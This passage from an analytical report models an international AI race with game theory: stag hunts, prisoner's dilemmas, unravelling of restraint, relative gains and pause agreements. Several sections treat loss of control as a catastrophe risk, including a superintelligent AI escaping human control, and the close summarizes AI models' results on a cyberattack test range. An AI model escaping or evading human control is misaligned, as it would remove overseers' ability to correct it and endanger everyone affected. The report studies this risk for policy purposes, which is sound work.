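The same logic applies when temptation outgrows the value of cooperation. Suppose the states in the AI example start with full restraint and relax it by 20% every period, and that the value of cooperation is proportional to the degree of restraint and temptation to the square of that degree. At date 5, restraint is down to about a third of its original level. A state that breaks out then gains 1.6 and loses 2.2 in future payoffs, whereas under full restraint it would gain 15.2 and lose 12.8. The gain stays below the loss at every later date, so the arrangement never fails, but by date 10 only about a tenth of the original restraint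 is left.

An agreement to pace AI development could take this form, for instance as a limit on training compute that rises on a schedule, but a pause could not, since a state either keeps to it or does not. Pacing would also have to meet the smoothness conditions in Bernheim and Dasgupta's theorem. If a slightly faster state wins the whole contest, a state loses a lot by slowing down even a little, and the temptation to defect no longer shrinks with the square of restraint. The states would also need to detect small departures from the agreed speed, which is harder than noticing that a rival has ended a pause.

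### Doubt about the rival

Unravelling also assumes that each state is sure how its rival thinks. Kreps and colleagues relaxed this assumption. In their main model, two players play the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, without discounting, and one of them thinks there is a small chance, p, that the other can play only tit for tat. An opponent without that restriction then has a reason to imitate tit for tat, because cooperating preserves the doubt and gives the other player a reason to keep cooperating. If it defects first, it reveals that it isn't restricted to tit for tat, and both players defect for the rest of the game.

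The benefit of preserving the doubt grows with the number of rounds left, while the immediate gain from defecting stays the same. Kreps and colleagues showed that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on p but not on the length of the game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a p of 10%, their formula implies that an ordinary player imitates tit for tat while more than 62 rounds remain. If p is 1%, the figure is 602. They note that these limits are loose, so cooperation may last much longer. Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in an experiment in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and their results supported it.

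Cooperation can last until near the end even if the first player knows that its opponent is ordinary, as long as this is not common knowledge. Suppose the opponent is unsure whether the first player knows. The opponent keeps imitating tit for tat in case the first player is fooled, and the first player acts as if it were, because both benefit.

Few governments would believe that a rival can only play tit for tat. A second model from Kreps and colleagues fits AI better. In it, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to defecting against a cooperator, as in a stag hunt. There is then an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. Two governments could easily have this doubt about each other, since experts disagree about whether winning an AI race would benefit the winner.

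This route requires doubt on both sides. If everyone knows that one player would defect against a cooperator, both defect throughout. A government that publicly commits to winning the race may therefore remove the doubt that could have sustained restraint. Even when there is doubt on both sides, defecting in every round remains an equilibrium in this model, so cooperation also depends on each side expecting it.

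Kreps and colleagues kept the payoffs constant, and doubt about the rival may do less to preserve restraint when payoffs grow. In the AI example, suppose an ordinary state faces a rival that is certain to follow the grim trigger. The state does best by keeping to restraint until date 9 and then breaking out. Because temptation grows by 50% a period and the discount factor is 0.6, waiting one period reduces the present value of the temptation by only 10%, and the state collects the value of cooperation in the meantime. By date 9, temptation has risen from 2 to 77. Believing that the rival is sincere can therefore preserve restraint for some time, but the eventual breakout is much larger.

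### Gains that punishment cannot take back

The condition for restraint treats a breakout as a gain for one round, although it may leave a state permanently stronger. Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024), in *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*, capture such lasting gains in the shared-pie model described earlier. Two players, A and B, own shares s and 1 − s of a pie of size P. In each round, each player either contributes to the pie, which adds w to its size, or tries to seize k of the other's share. Let x be 1 for a player who contributes and 0 for one who tries to seize. The pie and A's share then change as follows:

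Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + w(x_A + x_B)

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + k(x_B − x_A)

The share always stays between 0 and 1. After these changes, A receives sₜPₜ for the round and B receives the rest. If only one player tries to seize, it succeeds. If both try, neither the shares nor the pie changes.

This last rule limits what punishment can do. Suppose A seizes k while B contributes, and B responds by trying to seize in every later round. A can defend its new share by doing the same. B stops the pie from growing but cannot recover what it lost, so A keeps (s + k)(P + w) in every later round.

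The table gives one player's payoff in a round for each starting pie size, assuming equal shares, a growth step w of 1 and a share step k of 1/8.

| Pie at the start | Both contribute | Seize while the other contributes | Contribute while the other seizes | Both seize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.19 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 3.25 | 3.44 | 2.06 | 2.25 |

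With a pie of 0.5 or 2.5, contributing gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does. With a pie of 4.5, seizing gives the higher payoff whatever the other does, although both players would be better off if both contributed. The round becomes this kind of prisoner's dilemma once the pie exceeds 3, or in general (w/k)s − w. A pie that starts at 0.5 therefore grows to 2.5 and then to 4.5, where it stops.

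At 4.5, temptation is 0.19 and the value of cooperation is 1. With these values, the grim trigger would sustain cooperation in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma at any discount factor above 0.16, but no discount factor is high enough in the pie model.

Patience would matter if both players expected to contribute forever. Each would then be willing to continue until the pie exceeded 8/(1 − d) − 5, which is 75 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 795 at 0.99. Beyond that size, the growth still to come is worth less than an eighth of the existing pie. But once both players know that growth must end by that size, no later cooperation depends on the last contribution. A player who contributes in that round receives s(P + 2w) in every round from then on, while one who seizes receives (s + k)(P + w). Discounting multiplies both amounts by 1/(1 − d), so it cannot affect the choice, and the player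 seizes at any size above 3. The same reasoning applies one step earlier, and so on down to 3. The unravelling stops there because below 3 contributing is better even if conflict follows. In a later version of the paper, Delgado-Vega and Lee (2026) call the size at which growth stops inefficiently low.

The player with the smaller share stops contributing first, because it gets less of any growth and has more to seize. Suppose A starts with three quarters of a pie of 0.5. Both contribute once, and then B seizes an eighth of the pie in each of the next two rounds while A keeps contributing. The shares are then equal, the pie is 4.5 and growth ends. In an AI agreement, the state that is behind might also be the first to defect.

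Delgado-Vega and Lee find similar patterns in advertising. From 1914 to 1940, when the cigarette market was expanding, most advertising increased demand for all producers, but by the 1960s firms were using it to take customers from each other. This evidence is only suggestive, because a maturing market also has less room to grow, whereas in the model each contribution adds the same amount regardless of the market's size.

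For AI, the seized share could stand for the expertise or trained models that a state keeps after a secret breakout. One weakness of the comparison is that conflict stops the pie from growing, while an AI race would probably raise the stakes further.

Delgado-Vega and Lee also tested how far the result depends on their assumptions.

| Change to the model | Does growth still stop? |
|---|---|
| One player is more patient than the other | Yes, at the same size |
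| The pie has a maximum size | Yes |
| Contributions add less as the pie grows | Yes |
| Players can divide their effort between contributing and seizing | Yes, in a simple example |
| The share step shrinks slowly as the pie grows | Yes |
| The share step shrinks quickly as the pie grows | Not necessarily |
| Conflict destroys a small part of the pie each round | Yes, though growth and decline may alternate |
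| Conflict destroys a large part of the pie each round | Not necessarily |
| The pie grows by a small percentage | Yes |
| The pie grows by a larger percentage | Not necessarily |

Dividing effort does not help here, although cooperation by degrees could prevent unravelling in Bernheim and Dasgupta's games. Shrinking the share k that a player can seize in one step helps only if k falls fast enough to keep the amount the player can seize, k times P, below a fixed limit. An AI agreement would therefore need to make a breakout yield an ever smaller share of the advantage as AI became more valuable.

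Destructive conflict adds a threat that the original model lacks, because a player who seizes a larger share then owns part of a shrinking pie. With a share step of 1/8 and a discount factor of 0.9, the proof that growth stops applies only if conflict destroys less than about 1.4% of the pie per round. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.13%. If an AI race carries a serious risk of war or a major accident, its expected damage could easily exceed these limits, and patient states might be able to sustain cooperation.

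It matters just as much that the pie grows by a fixed amount. As the pie gets larger, an eighth of it becomes more valuable, while each round of joint contributions still adds only 2. Temptation therefore outgrows the value of future cooperation, which eventually ends restraint in the growth condition. If the pie grows by a fixed percentage instead, both rise in proportion, so its size doesn't affect the comparison. With equal shares, a share step of 1/8 and a discount factor of 0.9, the threat of permanent conflict can sustain contributions forever if they enlarge the pie by at least about 2.1% a round. Above about 11%, total payoffs become infinite and the calculation no longer applies. Patience matters here too, since the minimum rises to about 4.6% at a discount factor of 0.8.

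Delgado-Vega and Lee doubt that percentage growth can continue indefinitely, and point to evidence that new ideas are becoming harder to find. AI might reverse that trend if it speeds up research. But faster growth would help restraint only if the growth depended on cooperation, or at least continued under it. If a state could get most of the growth by racing alone, it would keep that growth after a breakout, and the threat of ending cooperation would do little to deter it.

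## How a larger prize turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma

A government deciding whether to race weighs its survival, the power it might gain and the cost of each policy. The payoffs T, C, R and S combine all three. Separating these considerations shows how a stag hunt can become a prisoner's dilemma as power becomes more valuable, and how a higher risk of catastrophe can turn it back.

### The parts of each payoff

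Let Y be the value a state places on survival, and Z the value of strategic control, meaning the power to shape military, economic and political affairs once advanced AI exists. If both states follow the same policy, each gets half of Z. A state that breaks out gets a share m, and its restrained rival gets the rest. A catastrophe, such as an AI that nobody can control or a war that ruins both sides, destroys Y and Z together. Its probability is p₀ if neither state races, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. Racing and pausing also have costs, which a state pays whether or not a catastrophe follows. The payoffs are then:

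C = (1 − p₀)(Y + Z/2) − pausing cost

T = (1 − p₁)(Y + mZ) − racing cost

R = (1 − p₂)(Y + Z/2) − racing cost

S = (1 − p₁)(Y + (1 − m)Z) − pausing cost

Each state counts only its own payoff here and gives no weight to its rival's.

Suppose Y = 1 and m = 1, so that a breakout wins complete control. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both states pause and 40% if at least one races. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values.

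### Raising the prize

With these numbers, the two differences that determine the type of game are

T − C = 0.15Z − 0.9

R − S = 0.3Z − 0.6

If Z is below 2, both differences are negative, and a state does best by pausing whatever its rival does. Between 2 and 6, only R − S is positive and the game is a stag hunt. Above 6, both are positive and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

**Z = 4: stag hunt**

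| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| Race | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

**Z = 8: prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4.3, 4.3 | 0.4, 4.6 |
| Race | 4.6, 0.4 | 2.2, 2.2 |

Only Z differs between the two tables. Mutual restraint gives a state half of the control with a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so each extra unit of Z adds 0.45 to C. A breakout gives it all of the control with a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so each extra unit adds 0.6 to T. A larger prize therefore makes both options more valuable, but it adds more to the value of breakout.

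Restraint becomes more fragile well before Z reaches 6. At Z = 3, a state should pause if it believes there is at least a 40% chance that its rival will pause too. The required chance rises to 67% at Z = 4, 86% at Z = 5, and 100% at Z = 6. A growing prize can therefore start a race between two states that both still prefer mutual restraint, because each needs more confidence in the other than it has.

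### Raising the risk

At Z = 8, the payoff from a breakout is 9(1 − p₁) − 0.8, while the payoff from mutual restraint is 4.3. If the racing risk p₁ rises above about 43%, a breakout has the lower payoff and the game is a stag hunt again. Above 85%, pausing is the best choice even if the rival races. The table gives the thresholds in Z for other levels of racing risk, with the other parameters unchanged.

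| Risk if anyone races | Pausing is always best if Z is below | The game is a prisoner's dilemma if Z is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 20.0 |
| 60% | 3.0 | No value of Z is enough |

Between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt. This range exists only because racing adds to the risk. If the risk were 10% under every policy, the two thresholds would coincide at 1.3. The range widens quickly as the racing risk rises above 10%, and once that risk reaches 55%, no prize can produce a prisoner's dilemma. At that level, a state is half as likely to survive a race as mutual restraint, so winning all of the control is worth no more than sharing it under mutual restraint.

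RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion. Its "wonder weapons" strengthen the incentive to compete, but its last model adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, which the paper finds could create conditions for cooperation.

The share of control that a breakout wins, m, matters as much as the size of the prize. At Z = 8, the game is a stag hunt again if m is between about 63% and 94%, and below 63% pausing is best whatever the rival does. If m is 75% or less, no value of Z produces a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to expect a limited advantage. AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence only by enabling a first strike that destroys nearly all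 of a rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon considers both unlikely, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed in an operation that nobody can test, and because a rival could smuggle weapons in instead of firing missiles. North Korea's small arsenal already protects it from invasion by far richer states. If Fearon is right, a state that wins the race might become much richer but still could not dictate to a nuclear-armed rival.

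### When a bigger prize brings more risk

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the prize and the risk rise together. It accepts, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case for racing: the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. It derives three dangers from these assumptions.

The first danger is war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the leading state finishes its AI project, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the conflict limited. The leading state could avoid war if the rival could keep up by stealing its research, but then racing would not give the leading state a lasting lead.

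The second danger is loss of control. If AI improved gradually, other states would have time to catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very rapid jump in capability. Such a jump would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and any system able to defeat the world's armies would be disastrous if it escaped control.

The third danger is a domestic coup, which would be easier because the few people who controlled such a system would have the same decisive advantage over their own country's institutions.

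A decisive advantage therefore raises both Z and the risk of racing, and the type of game depends on which effect is larger. *The Manhattan Trap* takes no position on how likely loss of control is, so it does not establish that the risk is high enough to make the game a stag hunt. But a state has to get past all three dangers to win. If each has an independent 18% chance of ruining it, the combined risk is about 45%, just above the 43% threshold at Z = 8. However, a leader who expects to hold the concentrated power may not count the third danger as a loss. With only the first two, the combined risk would be about 33%, and the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma.

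*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that a state needs less confidence that its rival will hold back as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This is true if the gap widens because racing becomes more dangerous. At Z = 4, raising the racing risk from 40% to 50% lowers the required confidence from 67% to 33%. But if the gap widens because the prize grows, the required confidence can rise. Between Z = 4 and Z = 5, the gap grows from 1.5 to 1.65, while the required confidence rises from 67% to 86%. The claim that imperfect verification is enough is therefore safest when the stakes come mostly from danger rather than from the prize.

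### How much survival outweighs control

Several models differ mainly in how they weigh survival against control. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, assumes that the payoff is zero if neither side builds superintelligence, and that losing is as bad as winning is good. A breakout is then worth less than mutual restraint if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + k), where k is the loss from a catastrophe divided by the gain from winning. The threshold is 10% if k is 9 and 1% if k is 99. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both lead AI companies, have put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more.

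A 10% risk is far below the 43% threshold at Z = 8 because the post gives much more weight to survival. With the post's k of 9, survival is worth four times as much as control, while in the Z = 8 example, control is worth eight times as much as survival. A growing prize lowers k. If the gain from winning tripled while the harm from a catastrophe stayed the same, k would fall from 9 to 3 and the threshold would rise to 25%. A comment under the post suggests that leaders might put a high value on winning because superintelligence could extend their own lives.

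*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses four variables:

- The capability gap between the two states.
- The winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, the loser gets nothing from the winner's AI.
- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, relative to the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty, which determines how much a lead in capability or speed improves the odds of winning.

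A pausing state takes no risk of losing control if it wins, while a racing state takes a 15% risk in exchange for greater speed. Suppose that the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model's units). If one state races while the other pauses, the racer has an 82% chance of winning. The formulas then give three ranges for the relative cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence:

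| Relative cost | Result | Name in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Either mutual restraint or mutual racing can last | Trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |

When the winner takes everything, this relative cost equals Y divided by Z. A prisoner's dilemma therefore begins once control is worth more than about 0.6 times as much as survival, compared with six times in the example above. The threshold is lower mainly because the model puts the risk of racing at only 15% and attaches no extra cost to racing. Because the threshold depends so heavily on such assumptions, any single estimate of it deserves little weight.

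Doubling the uncertainty lowers the model's two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed then adds less to the chance of winning. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9. Either change makes restraint possible at a lower level of harm from catastrophe.

A fourth region, Subversion, appears when one state is far ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states follow the same policy. If the relative cost is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best by pausing, because it will probably win anyway and prefers to win safely. The trailing state does best by racing, which raises its chance from 12% to 38% if the leader pauses. An agreement would then have to change only the trailing state's incentives.

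*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concludes that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see an uncontrolled AI as costly. It cites an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity, and a declaration on AI risk by 28 countries. This evidence concerns only the cost, but the model depends on the cost relative to the prize. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, the states are in the Trust region. If the value of winning doubles and the harm stays the same, the relative cost falls to 1.5, which puts them in the Preemption region. Restraint can therefore become harder even as concern about AI grows, if the expected value of winning grows faster than the expected harm.

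### What a catastrophe would destroy

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, treat catastrophe differently. In their model, which they developed at RAND, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The first receives A and the second receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

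(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the expected gain from accelerating while the rival does not. If x is 0.2 and A − B is 10, this gain is 3, so a cost above 3 makes the game a stag hunt, which the paper calls a coordination game. If the prize doubles, the cost has to exceed 6 for the game to remain a stag hunt.

A − B corresponds to Z, but here the cost of catastrophe does not grow with the prize. A large enough prize therefore always produces a prisoner's dilemma, however dangerous acceleration is. In the formulas with Y and Z, a catastrophe also destroys the prize, so a high enough risk can deter a breakout however large Z is. Which assumption fits better depends on the kind of catastrophe. The formulas with Y and Z fit an AI that escapes all human control, since the winner would be left with nothing, but they fit an engineered pandemic less well, since it might harm both countries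 badly and still leave one of them in the lead. Abraham and colleagues mention linking costs to rewards as a possible extension.

Their model also has no range in which pausing is best whatever the other country does. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full loss, so the other avoids none of it by pausing.

In a repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with probability q, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. If those returns are the same at either pace and both countries follow the grim trigger, restraint lasts when c exceeds q(0.5 − x)(A − B). At a q of 10%, the cost must exceed 0.3, compared with 3 in the single round. The threshold is lower because a country that accelerates gains an advantage for only one round before its rival responds, but commits both to a dangerous race until AGI arrives. The threshold rises with both the prize and q, so restraint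 would weaken as AGI came closer. Higher interim returns from joint restraint would help offset this.

### Whether mutual restraint is still available

Others argue that a decisive first-mover advantage forces a race whatever the danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being behind permanently. He concluded that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy.

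*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) formalizes this argument. The first state to deploy AGI wins the prize, while a catastrophe would harm both states equally. The expected harm therefore cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Suppose that deployment costs 1, the AGI has a 60% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 10. For a prize of 5, the leader expects 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 − 1 = −2. The follower, who gets no prize, expects −4. Deploying first is therefore better than following, even though the leader expects a loss.

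Tan calls the range of prizes in which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from 1.7 to 8.3. If the loss from a catastrophe is 20 instead of 10, the region extends to 15. The greater danger widens the range of prizes for which deployment is a mistake, but it does not make states deploy at a lower prize. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the same idea to Washington and Beijing, arguing that both know the technology is unsafe but each fears the other's success more.

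In this report's letters, Tan compares T with S and leaves out C. With a prize of 5, the states would lose nothing if neither deployed, which is better for both than −2 or −4. Everywhere in the suicide region, deploying first is by definition worth less than not deploying at all, so the states would not be in a prisoner's dilemma if mutual restraint were available. Each would deploy only because it expected the other to. The same is true of the example at Z = 4, where a breakout is worth 2.2 and being left behind 0.4, but mutual restraint is worth 2.5.

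Tan defends leaving C out by arguing that Abraham and colleagues study a different game. In their game, countries choose before the race starts, while in Tan's they are already racing and take the rival's acceleration for granted. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether two states can still stop a race that has begun. If they cannot, the harm of a catastrophe does little to deter either state, since it may happen whatever that state does.

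Even then, the harm cancels out only if a second racer adds nothing to the risk. At Z = 4, with a 40% risk when one state races, the other state would do better to stay out if joining raised the risk above 60%. Joining could well raise it that far if competition led both states to cut safety work.

### Assurance and enforcement

The type of game determines what an agreement has to do. In the stag hunt at Z = 4, it mainly has to assure each state that the other is more than 67% likely to show restraint. Inspections, monitoring of data centres and protection for whistleblowers could all contribute. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that these measures are sufficient and that the harder problem is the political will to make an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In a stag hunt, early racing could therefore destroy the trust on which restraint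 depends.

At Z = 8, a state gains 0.3 from a breakout even if it is certain its rival will pause. Better monitoring does not change this unless a breach also has consequences. A penalty of slightly more than 0.3 would turn the game back into a stag hunt, but each state would still need to be almost certain that the other will pause. Lowering the required confidence to 67% would take a penalty of 1.2.

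*The Manhattan Trap* argues that states are unlikely to be able to provide such enforcement, because no realistic commitment could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. This hardly matters in a stag hunt, but it is a reason for pessimism if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Contrary to the paper, Tan concludes that pause agreements will probably fail unless they change the payoffs, for example by sharing the prize.

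Repetition could also enforce restraint. If the round at Z = 8 could repeat, temptation would be 0.3 and the value of cooperation 2.1, so the grim trigger would sustain restraint at any discount factor of at least 0.125. At Z = 20, the minimum would be 0.35. It approaches 0.5 as Z grows but never reaches it, because temptation always remains 1.8 below the value of cooperation. Patient states could therefore sustain restraint even when the prize is very large. But the rival must still be able to respond after a breakout, and a state that had won complete control could prevent any response.

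### States that see different games

Governments may disagree about the value of control or the risk of racing, and so about which game they are playing. The description of an AI risk can easily fit more than one game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match 1,612 AI risks with six standard games. The model judged that 604 of the risks involved strategic interaction, and it matched each of those with three games on average. The researchers had told it to be inclusive, so the average reflects how loosely a verbal description identifies a game and does not measure disagreement among governments.

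Suppose one state values control at 4, the other values it at 8, and they agree on everything else. The second state will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will race too and get 1.0 by its own valuation, although it would have preferred mutual restraint, which would give it 2.5. If it does not know, it may pause and get only 0.4. Mutual restraint therefore fails in a single round if even one state faces a prisoner's dilemma.

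Mistaken suspicion can have the same effect. If both states value control at 4, each prefers mutual restraint. But if each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other values it at 8, each sees at most a 60% chance that the other will show restraint. Each requires 67%, so both race. At Z = 5, a suspicion of 15% would be enough to make them race. Writing about preventive attacks in the collection that includes Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller similarly argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right.

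Abraham and colleagues and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* both assume that the two states see the payoffs the same way, and leave differing beliefs to future work. Shared evidence about the danger could bring the states' beliefs closer together. If both came to believe that racing carried a 50% risk, even the state that values control at 8 would be in a stag hunt. It would then pause if it thought its rival was at least 70% likely to pause too.

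Evidence of danger can also have the opposite effect if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Tan calls the incentive to deploy first the "saviour premium", which equals the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the state's estimates of its own and its rival's chances of deploying safely. If a state puts its own chance at 70% and its rival's at 60%, and a catastrophe costs 10, the premium is 1. That would offset the full cost of deployment in the earlier example, so the state would rather deploy first than follow for any prize. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe doubles the premium. Both states can believe at the same time that their own deployment would be safer.

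## Concern for relative gains as AI's strategic value grows

The payoffs so far count only what each state gets for itself. A government may also care how much its rival gets, because a rival that gains more now could be a greater threat later. International relations scholars call this a concern for relative gains. It can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma even if neither the prize nor the risk of catastrophe changes.

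### Whether states compare their gains

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that international institutions do not secure cooperation just by protecting states from cheating, because states also worry about relative gains. Since no authority protects states from one another, each wants above all to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. A state may therefore refuse an arrangement that would bring it large gains if it expects its partner to gain more. Grieco expected this concern to be weaker between allies than between antagonists.

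The two schools also disagreed about benefits that spill over from industry to the military. Grieco's opponents would expect such benefits to encourage agreement because they increase the total gain, while Grieco expected them to discourage it because an unequal gain would matter more. This disagreement applies well to AI, since companies and armed forces can use the same models.

Grieco also put the idea into a formula. If a state receives V and its partner receives W, the state values the outcome at

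V − g(W − V)

where g measures its sensitivity to the gap. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that the formula is milder than Grieco's words. Suppose a state expects 25 from an arrangement, its partner expects 60, and g is 0.7. The formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts, even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout considered this a flaw in the formula. It may be a strength, because a government can dislike an unequal deal and still prefer it to no deal.

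Using a 1991 model, Duncan Snidal accepted that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but found that its effect diminishes as the number of states grows. A simple calculation, separate from Snidal's model, shows why. Suppose two states make a deal worth 1 to each and nothing to anyone else, and each cares only about how far it is ahead of the average of its rivals. If there are no other states, the deal is worth nothing to either. With three states, it is worth 0.5 to each partner, and with five, 0.75, because each partner also moves ahead of the states outside the deal. An AI rivalry between the United States and China alone is therefore the least favourable case for cooperation.

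Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked why states care about relative gains. Earlier writers had given states different preferences, but Powell assumed that states want only their own gains and varied the constraints they face, above all the cost of using force. When force is too costly to be realistic, unequal gains do little harm and states can cooperate. When the cost is low, a state that has gained more can use its advantage against its partner, so cooperation fails. The title of the essay *['Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point]* could summarize this result, and the essay makes a comparison with economics.

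The 2024 essay points out that economists assume firms seek profit under both competition and monopoly, and explain their different behaviour by the market they face. Similarly, a state's concern for relative gains needs explaining, and its security environment can explain it.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated how strong the concern for relative gains is. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result about larger numbers of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions. Powell defended the value of comparing different assumptions about preferences and constraints. The exchange narrowed the disagreement to the conditions that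 make the concern strong or weak, but did not settle how strong it is.

### Putting a weight on the rival's payoff

Suppose a state values each outcome at

own payoff − k × rival's payoff

A state cares only about its own payoff when k = 0, and only about the difference between its payoff and the other state's when k = 1. This is Grieco's formula on a different scale. If g is the coefficient in his formula, then k = g/(1 + g), so g = 1 corresponds to k = 0.5.

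The stag hunt at Z = 4 had payoffs of C = 2.5, T = 2.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.4. If both states have the same k, the payoffs become:

| k | C | T | R | S | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Any (stag hunt) |
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 2.16 | 0.90 | 0.18 | Any (stag hunt) |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 2.08 | 0.70 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 | −0.70 | 0.50 |
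| 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.88 | 0.20 | −1.36 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.80 | 0 | −1.80 | None |

A higher k lowers C much more than T, because the rival also receives 2.5 under mutual restraint but only 0.4 after a breakout. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when k exceeds (C − T)/(C − S), which is about 0.14 using the original payoffs. At k = 1, mutual restraint and mutual racing are worth the same, so the states gain nothing by cooperating.

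A state needs more confidence in its rival well before k reaches 0.14. With no concern for relative gains, it needs to be 67% sure that its rival will show restraint. That figure rises to 77% at k = 0.05 and 89% at k = 0.1.

Snidal thought that relative gains matter much less if the game does not start as a prisoner's dilemma. Whether that holds here depends on how far C exceeds T. The first stag hunt, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if k exceeds 0.4. The game at Z = 4 becomes one at a lower k because breakout was already almost as attractive as mutual restraint.

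A rising k can end restraint even if the material payoffs stay constant. Suppose k starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 a period until it reaches 1, and both states have a discount factor of 0.6. If the states ignored the prospect of a breakdown, restraint would first fail at date 5, when k is 0.5. But both know that they will have nothing to cooperate over once k reaches 1, so the backward argument applies, and they race from date 2. The unraveling stops there because the round is still a stag hunt at dates 0 and 1, and mutual restraint in a stag hunt needs no threat to support it. If k instead stopped rising at 0.4, restraint could last indefinitely.

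### How a lead becomes coercion

Powell's reasoning gives k a concrete meaning. Suppose a state cares only about its own payoff, but can use any lead over its rival to extract concessions later. If each unit of lead is worth g in later concessions, and each unit of deficit costs the same amount, the state's total payoff is

V + g(V − W)

This matches Grieco's formula, although the state does not dislike its rival's success. A breakout at Z = 4 creates a lead of 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8, so temptation becomes 1.8g − 0.3. The value of cooperation remains 1.5, because neither side leads under mutual restraint or mutual racing.

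The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once g exceeds one sixth, or when a lead yields later concessions worth more than about 17% of its size. A k of 0.5 requires concessions worth as much as the lead itself, and a k of 0.8 requires four times as much. Very high values of k therefore imply that a modest lead gives one state great power over the other. If g rises as AI improves, the temptation to defect grows while the value of cooperation does not, and this eventually ends restraint.

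AI could raise g by making it easier to disable a rival's networks, read its communications or find its forces. Nuclear weapons would keep g low if Fearon is right that AGI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence. In the extreme case, where one side can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, as *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* notes, because there may be no next round.

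### Evidence from cyber operations and codebreaking

The best recent evidence of AI's strategic value comes from cyberattack tests. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to compromise. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute's test networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alerts carries no penalty.

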